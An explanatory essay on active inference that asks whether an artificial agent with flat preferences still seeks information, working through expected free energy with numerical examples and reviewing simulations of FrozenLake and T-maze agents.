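# Can an artificial agent with no preferences be motivated to seek information?

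## The puzzle of an agent that prefers nothing and still explores

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory of perception and action in which an agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimising quantities known as free energies. Researchers use it to model brains and to build simulated artificial agents. Such an agent scores its options by how well the expected results match its preferences and by how much it expects to learn. A designer can make the preferences flat, so that no result counts as better than any other, and the agent will still act to reduce its uncertainty. Philosophers and modellers disagree about how to interpret this, because on a common view of motivation nothing acts unless it wants something.

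For example, an agent is in a dark room with a ball that is either red or blue, and it has no idea which. It can wait in the dark or switch on a lamp. Its designer has made it indifferent between seeing red, seeing blue and seeing only darkness. The agent switches on the lamp, even though nobody rewards it for finding out the colour and no later task depends on the answer.

The lamp example comes from Friston. In an interview quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, he says that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because doing so resolves uncertainty. He was talking about people, who have many other uses for a lit room. The agent with the ball has no other use for the light, so its case better isolates the role of resolving uncertainty.

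### What the agent consists of

The colour of the ball is a hidden state, a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. What the agent does observe is an outcome, and there are three of these: seeing red, seeing blue and seeing darkness. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, an introduction to the theory that compares it with reinforcement learning, describe the link between hidden states and outcomes as a generative model. This is a joint probability with two factors: how probable each hidden state is beforehand, and how probable each outcome is given the hidden state. With the lamp on, a red ball produces a sight of red. With the lamp off, a ball of either colour produces darkness, so darkness carries no news about the colour. (Strictly speaking, the position of the lamp is a hidden state too, but one about which the agent is already certain.)

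The agent's belief about the ball is a probability distribution over the hidden states, here one half for red and one half for blue. "Belief" does not imply conscious thought. When the agent observes an outcome, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, or by an approximation if the exact calculation is too large. The approximation minimises variational free energy, a measure of how badly the agent's beliefs fit the observations it already has.

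Entropy measures how uncertain such a belief is. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possibility by its logarithm, adding up the products and reversing the sign. Logarithms to base two give the entropy in bits. A belief split evenly between red and blue has an entropy of one bit, a belief that gives red nine chances in ten has about 0.47 bits, and certainty has zero. Entropy is a property of the belief, since the ball's colour is fixed throughout.

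A policy is a sequence of actions that the agent can choose. The agent in the dark room has two policies, each one step long. Before acting, it scores each policy by its expected free energy, and it is more likely to follow a policy with a lower score. The score combines how much information the agent expects to gain with how well the expected outcomes match its preferences.

Those preferences are also a probability distribution, this time over outcomes. The higher an outcome's probability, the more the agent favours it. An agent that liked red might give red 0.8 and the other two outcomes 0.1 each. Sajid and colleagues obtain the distribution from a utility function using a softmax, an operation that turns any list of numbers into probabilities summing to one. The result depends only on the differences between the numbers. If all three outcomes have the same utility, whether zero or a hundred,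 each gets a probability of one third, which is how this formalism represents indifference.

Active inference theorists also describe the preference distribution as a prior belief about what the agent will observe. The distribution plays the role of a utility function but is called a belief, so it is fair to ask how much the name matters.

### Three senses of "no preferences"

People who say that an agent has no preferences can mean at least three different things.

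People who say that an agent has no preferences may mean that its preference distribution is flat, as in the dark room, so every outcome on a chosen list has the same value. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a standard laboratory task in which people watch moving dots and judge their direction. It can make sense to model a person in that task as having no intrinsic preference for one direction over another, although the person still has to find out which way the dots are moving.

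They may mean instead that the agent receives no reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, the reward defines the agent's goal, so an agent without one has no goal. In active inference, by contrast, Sajid and colleagues explain that reward is one more observation, and the agent may favour any kind of observation or none. An agent could therefore favour warmth over cold without ever receiving a reward, or receive rewards and be indifferent to them, as in one of their simulations.

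A third possibility is that the agent has not yet learned its preferences. Some active inference agents start without any and acquire them from experience, by learning which kinds of outcome they can bring about and coming to favour those. Such an agent may settle into behaviour that minimises reward, which can look perverse from the standpoint of reinforcement learning. The agent is also indifferent only at first, and once it has preferences, anything it does might be due to them.

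Flat preferences are the main subject here because they make the puzzle hardest to avoid. An agent without a reward signal may still favour some outcomes over others, and an agent that is learning its preferences soon will. An agent with flat preferences favours none of its listed outcomes over the others while those preferences stay flat.

### The Humean theory and direction of fit

Everyday explanations of action refer to beliefs and desires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the examples of a rat that pulls a lever and a scientist who runs an experiment. The rat believes that pulling the lever will produce food, which it wants because it is hungry. The scientist believes that the experiment will produce data, and wants the data, perhaps out of curiosity.

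In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) trace the modern version of the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Smith. They state it as three claims: explaining an instrumental action always takes both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. For example, if I believe there is water in the kitchen, I will go there only if I also want a drink or something else the trip would bring.

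In this theory, "desire" covers what Davidson called pro-attitudes, which include liking, approval and the judgement that an act is one's duty. The Humean can therefore accept that people do things they have no craving to do. The terms "belief" and "desire" also need not be restricted to creatures with an inner life. Yon and colleagues call a state belief-like if it tracks what is probable, and desire-like if it tracks what is valuable to the agent. They allow that both may be implicit states, such as patterns of activity in a sensory system. If they are right, an artificial agent might have both.

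Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire by direction of fit. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world (mind-to-world fit), whereas the world should change when it doesn't match a desire (world-to-mind fit). Suppose an agent believes the ball is red, and the light shows that it is blue. The agent should then drop the belief. If the agent had instead wanted the ball to be red, seeing that it is blue would be no reason to drop the desire, though it might be a reason to paint the ball.

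The agent in the dark room has something belief-like, the even split between red and blue, which it revises on evidence. The natural place to look for a desire is its preference distribution, which does the job of a utility function, but that distribution is flat. The agent prefers no outcome to any other, so no action can bring the world closer to what it prefers. On the face of it, then, a Humean should expect the agent to stay where it is or pick a policy at random, but it explores instead.

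The case is even odder in terms of direction of fit. The agent changes the world by turning on the lamp, as it would if it were acting on a desire, but the change only serves to bring a belief into line with the colour of the ball, which was already settled.

One can respond by finding a desire somewhere else in the agent, by giving up the Humean theory, or by denying that the agent is motivated in the relevant sense. Junker and colleagues point out that anti-Humeans often keep the distinction between directions of fit and hold that a belief can have the world-to-mind direction too.

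### The dark room problem

The question comes from an older difficulty for predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. Active inference belongs to this family. Its basic notion of error is surprise, defined in information theory as the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. A certain outcome has a surprise of zero.

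By this measure, the agent in the dark room should leave the lamp off. If it waits, it will see darkness, which it expects with certainty, so its surprise will be zero. If it switches the lamp on, it will see red or blue, each with a probability of one half, and either will carry one bit of surprise. An agent that cared only about avoiding surprise at the next moment would stay in the dark, and if it were free to move, it would look for a dark room. People and other animals don't do this, which is puzzling if the purpose of their brains is to minimise surprise.

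Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, finds the idea as early as 1992, in a footnote by David Mumford, who compared a cortex that predicts the world perfectly to Nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation, not an objection. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensory data occur, agents should shut out all the data. If it depends on the agent's interpretation of the world, and any interpretation will do, the dark-room problem disappears, but the theory seems true by definition.

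Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room has few surprises for an animal that evolved to live in the dark, as some cave animals did. A creature whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find the same room very surprising and will leave it. On this reply, surprise depends on the gap between the sensory input and what the creature expects, not on how much the input varies.

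Klein regards the problem as a serious one about motivation, and *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) draws on his work to show why the obvious answers are too quick. Hunger need not drive an agent out of the room, because hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable. It gets worse and then the agent dies, and a mind that aims only at accurate prediction could follow the whole course without error. Sun and Firestone also worry that if we explain leaving by saying that creatures like us predict we will not stay in dark rooms, we could explain anything the same way. We could say, for example, that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still. An agent can also revise a failed prediction about its own behaviour, so it is unclear why a thirsty predictor would look for water when it could simply predict that it will not drink.

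On the Humean theory, an agent seems to need a state that disposes it to change the world before it will leave the dark room. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, complains that predictive processing has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, accept the description but deny that it is a fault. They argue that an agent can hold optimistic predictions, such as predicting adequate glucose even during a famine, firmly enough to act on them instead of revising them. They see no essential difference between desires and predictions, and they think direction of fit shifts with the agent's confidence.

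None of this helps with an agent whose preferences are flat, because it has no optimistic prediction to fulfil. Under its preference distribution, darkness is exactly as surprising as a red ball or a blue one, so the appeal to a creature's model gives it no reason to stay in the dark or to leave. We still need to explain why such an agent would actively explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this question from why agents avoid dull places.

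Their own answer was that an agent that finds all outcomes equally good will try to visit all of them equally often. Such an agent would switch on the lamp, since seeing red or blue is more varied than seeing darkness. But it would just as readily switch on a lamp that glowed red or blue at random and left the ball in shadow, so their answer explains why the agent would seek variety but not why it would seek information.

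Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, explain exploration as a search for information. An agent has to minimise prediction error over the long run, not just at the next moment, and it will do that badly if it stays ignorant. It therefore does better to accept some surprise now in order to learn how the world works, which makes reducing uncertainty a reason in itself to leave the room. They answer Sun and Firestone's worry that the idea is empty by pointing out that the mathematics of expected free energy yields specific predictions, for instance about where people will move their eyes. They do not claim that it will explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

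Seth and colleagues justify curiosity by its later benefits, but this doesn't explain why the agent would seek the ball's colour, since it has no further predictions to make about the ball and will never use the colour. Sajid and colleagues make the stronger claim that in active inference, information has value of its own, whether or not it ever leads to reward, and that an agent with no rewarding outcomes will still be curious. If they are right, the agent will reach for the lamp even if the simulation will end as soon as the light comes on.

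## Why information gain remains when preferences are flat

We need the formula for expected free energy to see why the agent reaches for the lamp. Variational free energy scores a belief against an outcome the agent has already observed, and expected free energy extends this to outcomes that have yet to happen. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) makes the extension in two steps. It lets the agent's beliefs depend on a policy, and it averages over the outcomes the agent predicts under that policy, because the agent cannot know beforehand which one it will get.

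Let s stand for a hidden state, o for an outcome and π for a policy. Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state before it observes anything, and Q(s | o, π) is the belief it would hold after observing o. C(o) is the preference distribution. The expected free energy of a policy is

G(π) = E[ ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(o) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and E is an average over all combinations of state and outcome, each weighted by its predicted probability under the policy. The preferences enter only through the last term. Variational free energy uses the outcome's probability under the agent's own model there, while expected free energy uses the preference distribution instead. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) gives the two distributions different symbols, which helps because an agent can prefer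 to see red without predicting that it will.

### Two ways to split the score

The first two terms of the formula compare the agent's beliefs before and after the outcome. With the sign reversed, their average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Writing D for this divergence, we get

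G(π) = − E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln C(o) ]

which is minus the information gain, minus the pragmatic value. An agent can therefore lower its score by choosing a policy whose outcomes will change its beliefs, or one whose outcomes it prefers. A change of belief need not make the agent more certain, since a surprising outcome can leave it more confused than before. Averaged over all the outcomes it predicts, though, the change equals the expected fall in the entropy of its belief, and that average is never negative.

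The other standard form comes from Bayes' rule, by which

Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π) = P(o | s) / Q(o | π)

In words, if seeing red makes a red ball 1.8 times as probable as it was, then a red ball makes seeing red 1.8 times as probable as it was. P(o | s) is the probability of an outcome given the state, and Q(o | π) is the probability the agent gives that outcome before it knows the state. When we substitute this into the formula, the beliefs about states drop out:

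G(π) = D( Q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + E[ − ln P(o | s) ]

This is risk plus ambiguity. Risk here is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers, and need not involve danger. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the state. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal, so an agent that minimises one minimises the other.

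### Making the preferences flat

Suppose there are n outcomes on the list and the agent favours none of them, so that C(o) is 1/n for each. The logarithm of 1/n is −ln n whichever outcome occurs. The pragmatic value is then −ln n for every policy, and we are left with

G(π) = ln n − information gain

The term ln n is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest score is the one with the most information gain.

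If the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, its information gain is the mutual information between hidden states and outcomes. Mutual information measures the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty the agent starts with.

The risk form gives the same result. When preferences are flat, risk equals ln n minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so an agent that minimised risk alone would seek varied outcomes, as Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues explained in 2013. An agent that also minimises ambiguity seeks information. Ambiguity is the part of the entropy that would remain even if the agent knew the state, and subtracting it leaves the part that carries information about the state.

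Many agents lack the computing resources for exact inference. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, show that approximate inference adds a term to the score, the average divergence between the belief the agent would reach and the one Bayes' rule would give. This term is never negative, and it is zero when inference is exact. An agent with flat preferences and poor inference therefore scores its policies partly by how inaccurate its inferences from their outcomes would be. With a ball of two possible colours, exact inference is easy, so the term is zero.

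Designers of learning agents use the same step. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) starts from expected free energy and drops the preference term because a uniform preference distribution makes that term constant.

However, the algebra starts from a given score that already includes information gain, and flattening the preferences only removes what competed with it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) says that active inference proposes information gain as an objective in its own right. Whether that proposal is justified is a separate question.

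### The most informative experiment

Statisticians already had a theory for choosing the most informative experiment, called optimal Bayesian design. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues trace it to work that includes a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. An experimenter who is unsure about some quantity considers each possible result of an experiment, works out how far that result would move her beliefs, and averages over the results. She then runs the experiment with the highest average. An agent with flat preferences chooses a policy in the same way, with a hidden state as the quantity, outcomes as the results and policies as the experiments.

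Which experiment is most informative depends on what the experimenter already believes. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two tests for a condition, where the expected information from each test depends on how probable the condition was beforehand. An experimenter usually has some use for the answer, but the formula for expected information gain doesn't include her reasons for wanting it.

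In the opposite limit, we keep the preferences and remove the information gain. The agent then maximises the expected value of ln C(o), which is ordinary expected utility with the log preference as the utility function. In a 2021 chapter, Sajid and colleagues describe active inference as Bayesian decision theory plus optimal Bayesian design. *Active Inference with People* (2026) applies both parts to experiments that adapt to their participants in real time. The experimenter picks the design with the lowest expected free energy and can read the log preference as a reward.

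### The lamp in numbers

Suppose the lamp in the dark room is dim and the ball appears in its true colour only 90% of the time. Red and blue are equally likely beforehand, and the agent is indifferent between seeing darkness, red and blue. The logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

If the agent stays in the dark, its information gain is zero.

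Before the agent switches on the lamp, its belief has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Afterwards, it will be 90% sure of whichever colour it sees, and a belief split 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The information gain is the difference, 0.368 nats.

The risk form gives the same answer. In the dark, the agent predicts darkness with certainty, while its preferences are spread evenly over three outcomes. The risk is ln 3, or 1.099, and there is no ambiguity. With the lamp on, the agent predicts red or blue with a probability of one half each. This is closer to the even spread, so the risk falls to 0.405. The lamp's errors add an ambiguity of 0.325, for a total of 0.731, 0.368 lower than in the dark.

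A lamp that glows at random and leaves the ball in shadow completes the comparison. The figures are in nats, each rounded separately.

| Policy | Information gain | Pragmatic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 0 | −1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Switch on the dim lamp | 0.368 | −1.099 | 0.405 | 0.325 | 0.731 |
| Switch on the random lamp | 0 | −1.099 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.099 |

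The random lamp has as much variety as the dim one, so its risk is the same, but its ambiguity exactly cancels its advantage over the dark. The agent is therefore indifferent between the random lamp and the dark.

### From scores to choices

Active inference turns scores into probabilities with the same softmax operation that turns utilities into preferences. The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−γ G(π)), where γ is a number called the precision. A high precision makes the agent stick closely to its scores, and a precision of zero would make it choose at random. For two policies only the difference between the scores matters, so

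probability of the lamp = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.368 γ))

The constant ln 3 cancels here because it multiplies every policy's weight by the same factor. Having ten equally good outcomes instead of three would make no difference. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues remove preferences by setting the preference term to zero. A uniform distribution over n outcomes would instead give −ln n, but this constant also cancels, so the policies' relative weights are the same either way.

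The agent chooses the lamp 59% of the time at a precision of 1 and 81% at a precision of 4. Schwartenbeck and colleagues vary the expected precision in their simulations from 1/8 to 8. The agent with the lamp would choose it 51% of the time at the lowest of these values and 95% at the highest.

An agent that chose between the two policies by tossing a coin would also learn the ball's colour fairly often. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call this random exploration and distinguish it from goal-directed exploration, in which the agent's uncertainty guides the choice. Turning on the lamp once is therefore weak evidence of an epistemic drive. Better evidence is that the agent chooses the lamp more than half the time, and does so less often when the lamp would reveal less.

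The formula predicts that second effect. After each action, an agent discards the rest of its policy and scores its options again with its updated beliefs. Suppose the agent has looked once, seen red, and is now 90% sure the ball is red. If the lamp's errors are independent between looks, the expected information gain from a second look is only 0.146 nats. There is an 18% chance that the second look will show blue, which would return the agent to an even split and bring the expected gain from another look back to 0.368 nats. If the second look shows red, the agent becomes 98.8% sure, and the expected gain from a third look is 0.021 nats.

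Once the agent is 99% sure, the gain is about 0.017 nats. It then chooses the lamp with a probability of 0.504 at a precision of 1 and 0.517 at a precision of 4, so the choice is nearly even. The lamp is still wrong one time in ten, so its ambiguity hasn't changed, but the agent now expects to see mostly red, which raises the lamp's risk from 0.405 to 0.756. The agent has no reason to prefer the dark either.

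### What information is worth in preferences

Information gain and pragmatic value are both in nats, and the score simply adds them, so one nat of information offsets one nat of log preference. We can use this to find how much the agent would have to like darkness before it left the lamp alone. Suppose it still treats red and blue alike but favours darkness over both. Staying in the dark gets the lower score once the log preference for darkness exceeds that for either colour by more than 0.368 nats. This is a mild preference. It makes darkness about 1.44 times as probable as each colour, which corresponds to a preference distribution of 0.42 for darkness and 0.29 each for red and blue. (With the softmax rule, an agent just past this point still switches on the lamp almost half the time.)

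A better lamp would make little difference. The agent's uncertainty about the ball is 0.693 nats, so no observation of the ball can be worth more than that, and an agent that favoured darkness by more than two to one would tend to leave even a perfect lamp off. Modellers often give their agents far stronger preferences. In one task in Schwartenbeck and colleagues' 2019 paper, a large reward has a log preference 4 nats above that of the starting position, which makes it about 55 times as probable. The information gained by observing the ball could not outweigh a preference that strong.

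Preferences can also give the agent a reason to turn on the lamp. An agent that gave red a preference of 0.8, and blue and darkness 0.1 each, would gain 1.04 nats of pragmatic value from the lamp in addition to 0.368 nats of information, because the lamp might show it red. If it flicked the switch, we could not tell whether it was curious or liked red. Flat preferences remove this ambiguity because the agent no longer prefers red.

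It matters, however, whether the preferences are flat over outcomes or over hidden states. In the 2021 chapter, Sajid and colleagues define risk as the distance between predicted and preferred hidden states, where van Oostrum and colleagues use outcomes. With hidden states, the two forms of the score are not always equal, and the risk form is an upper bound on the other. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) warns that replacing desired observations with desired states may alter what an agent does. In the dark room, it reverses the agent's choice.

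Suppose the designer makes the agent indifferent between all four combinations of ball colour and lamp position, and uses the version of the score with preferred states. Under either policy, the agent will be sure of the lamp's position and unsure of the ball's colour, so the risk is 0.693 nats. The policies differ only in ambiguity, which is zero in the dark and 0.325 nats with the dim lamp, so the agent tends to stay in the dark. This happens because indifference between states implies a preference between outcomes. Half of the four states produce darkness, while each colour makes up only a quarter of what the agent would see, so the agent in effect favours darkness over each colour by two to one. That preference is worth 0.693 nats, more than the information the lamp can provide. The result that flat preferences leave only information gain therefore holds when preferences are flat over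 outcomes, but a designer who flattens preferences over states may get an agent that avoids information.

### States and parameters

So far the agent has known how its lamp works and has been unsure only about the ball, but an agent can also be unsure about its own model. In an example from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, I am unsure about a hidden state if I wonder whether there is milk in my tea, and about a parameter if I wonder what milky tea tastes like. A parameter is a number in my model that links states to outcomes.

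When the model has unknown parameters, the score gains a term:

G(π) = − information about parameters − information about states − pragmatic value

Flat preferences make only the pragmatic value constant, so both kinds of information gain remain. Schwartenbeck and colleagues call seeking them model parameter exploration and hidden state exploration, and other authors call the gains novelty and salience, respectively. The risk form changes in the same way, and *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) writes it as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty.

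As an example of parameter exploration, suppose the agent knows that the ball is red, but the lamp is new to it. The lamp either shows the true colour every time or glows red or blue at random, and the agent finds the two equally likely. Looking at the lamp can't teach the agent anything more about the ball, but it can help the agent learn whether the lamp works. Seeing blue would prove that the lamp is random, and seeing red would be some evidence that it works. The expected gain is 0.216 nats, enough to make the agent choose the lamp about 70% of the time at a precision of 4.

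In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' simulations, the agent learns such parameters by counting. Each time it observes an outcome in a state, it adds to the count for that pair, and it estimates the probabilities from the proportions of the counts. Two agents may both estimate that an option pays out half the time, one from counts that total less than one and the other from counts in the hundreds. Another trial would change the first agent's estimate a lot and the second agent's hardly at all.

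This is why the two kinds of exploration can lead an agent to opposite choices. If an agent is certain that an option pays out at random half the time, the option is ambiguous and the agent can learn nothing from it, so hidden state exploration leads the agent to avoid it. If the agent only suspects that the option works this way, parameter exploration makes it attractive, because trying it will improve the agent's model. Parameter exploration is useful only if what the agent learns stays true. If the relevant facts change at random between trials, the agent has to find out the current state each time.

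Information about states does not always run out, because some actions create new uncertainty for the agent to resolve. If an agent's model treats the face of a fair coin as a hidden state, tossing the coin and looking at it yields 0.693 nats each time. The thousandth toss yields as much as the first, so the agent's score still favors another toss, even though the agent learns nothing lasting about the coin. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* leaves out the information about states for a similar reason and keeps only the information about parameters. Its agent observes its surroundings completely, so the information about states equals the entropy of the state the agent predicts, which is high wherever the world is unpredictable.

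## What simulated agents do without preferences

If the formula is right, an agent with flat preferences should go wherever it expects to learn the most and stop favouring any option once it has nothing left to learn. Sajid and colleagues simulated such an agent in a version of FrozenLake, a small game programmers use to compare learning agents. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021.

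### A lake with a goal and a hole

The lake is a 3×3 grid, numbered from 1 to 9 row by row. The agent starts on square 1, in the top left corner, and moves one square at a time. A Frisbee lies on square 6 or square 8, and the other has a hole. Both squares are three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, or after 15 moves. The agent scores 100 if it gets the Frisbee and nothing otherwise.

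The agent knows the layout of the lake and that squares 6 and 8 are special, but at first it does not know which of them has the hole. On every move it observes its position and whether its score is positive, negative or neutral. It carries its beliefs over from one episode to the next.

Sajid and colleagues gave one agent a log preference of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 nats for the hole, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under its preference distribution. For a second agent, they set the log preference of every outcome to zero. The second agent can still tell whether it has found the Frisbee or the hole, but it prefers neither.

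Over 200 runs of 500 episodes each, the agent with preferences averaged 99.88 and the agent without them averaged 50.03. The first score corresponds to 0.6 failures per run, which is close to the lowest average possible, because the agent has to guess in its first episode and will be wrong half the time. In a second version of the game, the Frisbee and the hole changed places five times during each run. The agent with preferences then averaged 98.90, or 5.5 failures per run, which is one for each swap and an average of half a failure for the first guess. The agent without preferences averaged 50.22.

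The second agent gets the Frisbee half the time because, as Sajid and colleagues explain, the goal and the hole are equally informative. If the agent finds the hole on square 6, it can infer that the Frisbee is on square 8, and the other way round. Before the first episode, a visit to either square therefore provides ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information. The agent has no reason to choose one square over the other, so on this view it is sensible for it to fall into the hole.

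This explanation fits the first episode but not the average. In the version without swaps, the agent learns where everything is as soon as it reaches one of the two squares. It therefore had nothing to find out in almost all of the 500 episodes, and the average mostly describes its behavior in those episodes.

### How a random walker would do

A walker that isn't looking for anything is a useful comparison for the agent. It chooses each of the four directions with equal probability and stays where it is if it walks into the edge of the grid. It reaches square 6 or square 8 within 15 moves 79% of the time, and half of those visits are to the Frisbee, so it averages 39.4 points. If it chooses only among moves that take it to another square, it averages 47.1.

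Both walkers score less than the agent's 50.03, so the agent was not simply walking at random. It must have reached one of the two squares in nearly every episode. But an agent with no curiosity could do the same. One that only ever moved right or down, for example, would also average about 50, so the score doesn't show why the agent reached those squares.

In a separate experiment that allows a closer comparison, Sajid and colleagues set all rewards and preferences to zero for three kinds of agent and ran 100 of each for 100 episodes. The first kind used active inference. The second used Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps probability distributions over how the world works and where the rewards are. The third used Q-learning, a simpler method that learns a value for each action from the rewards that follow it. The last two rows of the table give the calculated results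 for the random walkers.

| Agent | Average score | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 44.00 | 8.67 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 39.94 | 9.17 |
| Q-learning | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Random walker that can hit the edge | 39.4 | 9.2 |
| Random walker that avoids the edge | 47.1 | 6.6 |

The Q-learning agent circled until its moves ran out because it had no reward to learn from. Sajid and colleagues say that the other two agents kept exploring, and take this as a sign of information seeking. But the Bayesian reinforcement learner's results almost exactly match those of a random walker that sometimes hits the edge. The active inference agent did a little better than that walker and worse than a random walker that avoids the edge. An agent that moved at random with a slight tendency to avoid the edge would have produced the same figures.

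The active inference agent's score is also six points lower here than in the first experiment, although it had no preferences in either. With 10,000 episodes, that gap is too large to be chance, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have affected how the agent moved. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from either average.

### Exploring an unfamiliar lake

The agent's path is better evidence of information seeking than its score. In a further experiment, Sajid and colleagues put the agent on an unfamiliar lake. It had no preferences and no way of acquiring any. It had to learn what it would observe in each place by counting its observations, starting with the same count for every possible outcome. This is parameter exploration, whereas in the earlier experiments the agent had been unsure only about which of two squares had the hole.

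The simulation ran 15 times. In its first episode, the agent took an efficient path and never revisited a square. In the illustrated run, it moved right twice and then down to square 6. Over the next four episodes, it took new routes that did not overlap.

A random walker rarely reaches square 6 or 8 without wasting a move or revisiting a square. It does so in about 10% of episodes if it can hit the edge, and in 35% if it avoids the edge. Assuming that the runs are independent, the chance that a walker that avoids the edge would do so in all 15 first episodes is about one in eight million. Sajid and colleagues describe the paths and draw examples but do not count how often the agents doubled back, so the exact odds shouldn't be taken too seriously. Even so, a random walk is a very poor explanation of the behavior they describe.

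The agent went to places it knew little about and, once it had learned about them, went to others, as the formula predicts. Preferences can't explain this behavior, since the agent had none.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Sajid and colleagues expect this behaviour to fade. In a lake that never changes, an agent soon starts each episode already knowing everything it could learn during the episode. All its policies then get the same score, and the researchers say its behaviour will lose its purpose and come to resemble that of a reinforcement learning agent without rewards.

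This fading follows from the formula, but the average scores aren't good evidence that it happened. If the agent without preferences had become a random walker after its first few episodes, its average over 500 episodes would have been close to 39 or 47, not 50.

A maze experiment in Sajid and colleagues' 2021 chapter comparing active inference with optimal Bayesian design shows this more clearly. They placed a simulated mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with cheese in either the left or the right arm and a cue in the lower arm showing which. The mouse can move twice per trial, but if it enters the left or right arm it has to stay there. It knows all this, but starts each trial believing the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The arms give the expected result only 98% of the time.

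The simulation compared three agents over 50 trials. One maximised information gain, one maximised expected utility, and the third minimised expected free energy, which combines the two. For the two agents with preferences, finding the cheese was worth 6 nats and choosing the wrong arm of the maze was worth −6.

The agent motivated only by information went to the cue on its first move. On its second, it either stayed there or went back to the centre. It never went to the cheese, even though it now knew where the cheese was. Sajid and colleagues write that the agent "gets bored and does nothing after exploring its environment".

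The cue is the best place to learn about the cheese, but it is only slightly better than the upper arms. Visiting the cue removes all of the agent's uncertainty, a gain of 0.693 nats. Going straight to an upper arm and seeing whether cheese is there would provide 0.595 nats, because the arms are 98% reliable.

The agent that minimised expected free energy also went to the cue first, but then went to the arm with the cheese. Its visit to the cue is weaker evidence of an epistemic drive than the first agent's, because its preference for the cheese could also explain the visit.

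The information-seeking agent's second move is harder to explain. Once it has seen the cue, it has nothing more to learn, and it is indifferent between all outcomes. It should therefore be as willing to enter an upper arm as to stay at the cue, according to the formula. Flat preferences alone don't predict that it avoids the arms, though Sajid and colleagues call this unsurprising. The simulation may have included a small penalty for unpredictable outcomes, since the arms are the only places where the outcome is uncertain once the agent knows where the cheese is.

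The agent that maximised utility was indifferent between going to the cue and waiting at the centre, and in the first trial it waited and then chose the wrong arm. It was indifferent partly because each of its policies was a fixed sequence of two moves, and "cue, then left" is no more likely to end in cheese than "wait, then left". If the agent had planned to let its second move depend on what it saw, it would have valued the cue highly, since choosing an arm after seeing the cue is worth 5.76 nats on average, compared with zero for choosing blindly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents that care only about utility ignore useful information.

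The experimenters also kept a score, which played no part in the agents' decisions. An agent got 5 points for visiting the cue and then finding the cheese, 10 for going straight to the cheese, and −10 for choosing the wrong arm. An agent that goes to the cue and then to the cheese in all 50 trials earns 250 points, while one that never enters an upper arm earns none.

Unlike the agent on the lake, the mouse could not carry anything over from one trial to the next. The cheese stayed in the same arm for long stretches, including the last 20 trials, but the mouse could not learn this and started every trial uncertain. The information-seeking agent went to the cue throughout the experiment. It lost interest in the cue once it had seen it, but the interest returned at the start of the next trial.

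An agent without preferences also explores when its world keeps changing. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) used a larger lake and changed its map at different rates, from never to after every step. One of their agents had no preferences and could not learn any. It explored more when the map changed, as measured by how far apart its paths were in different episodes. Sajid and colleagues attribute this entirely to the agent's uncertainty about the state it was in.

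### Preferences that cut exploration short

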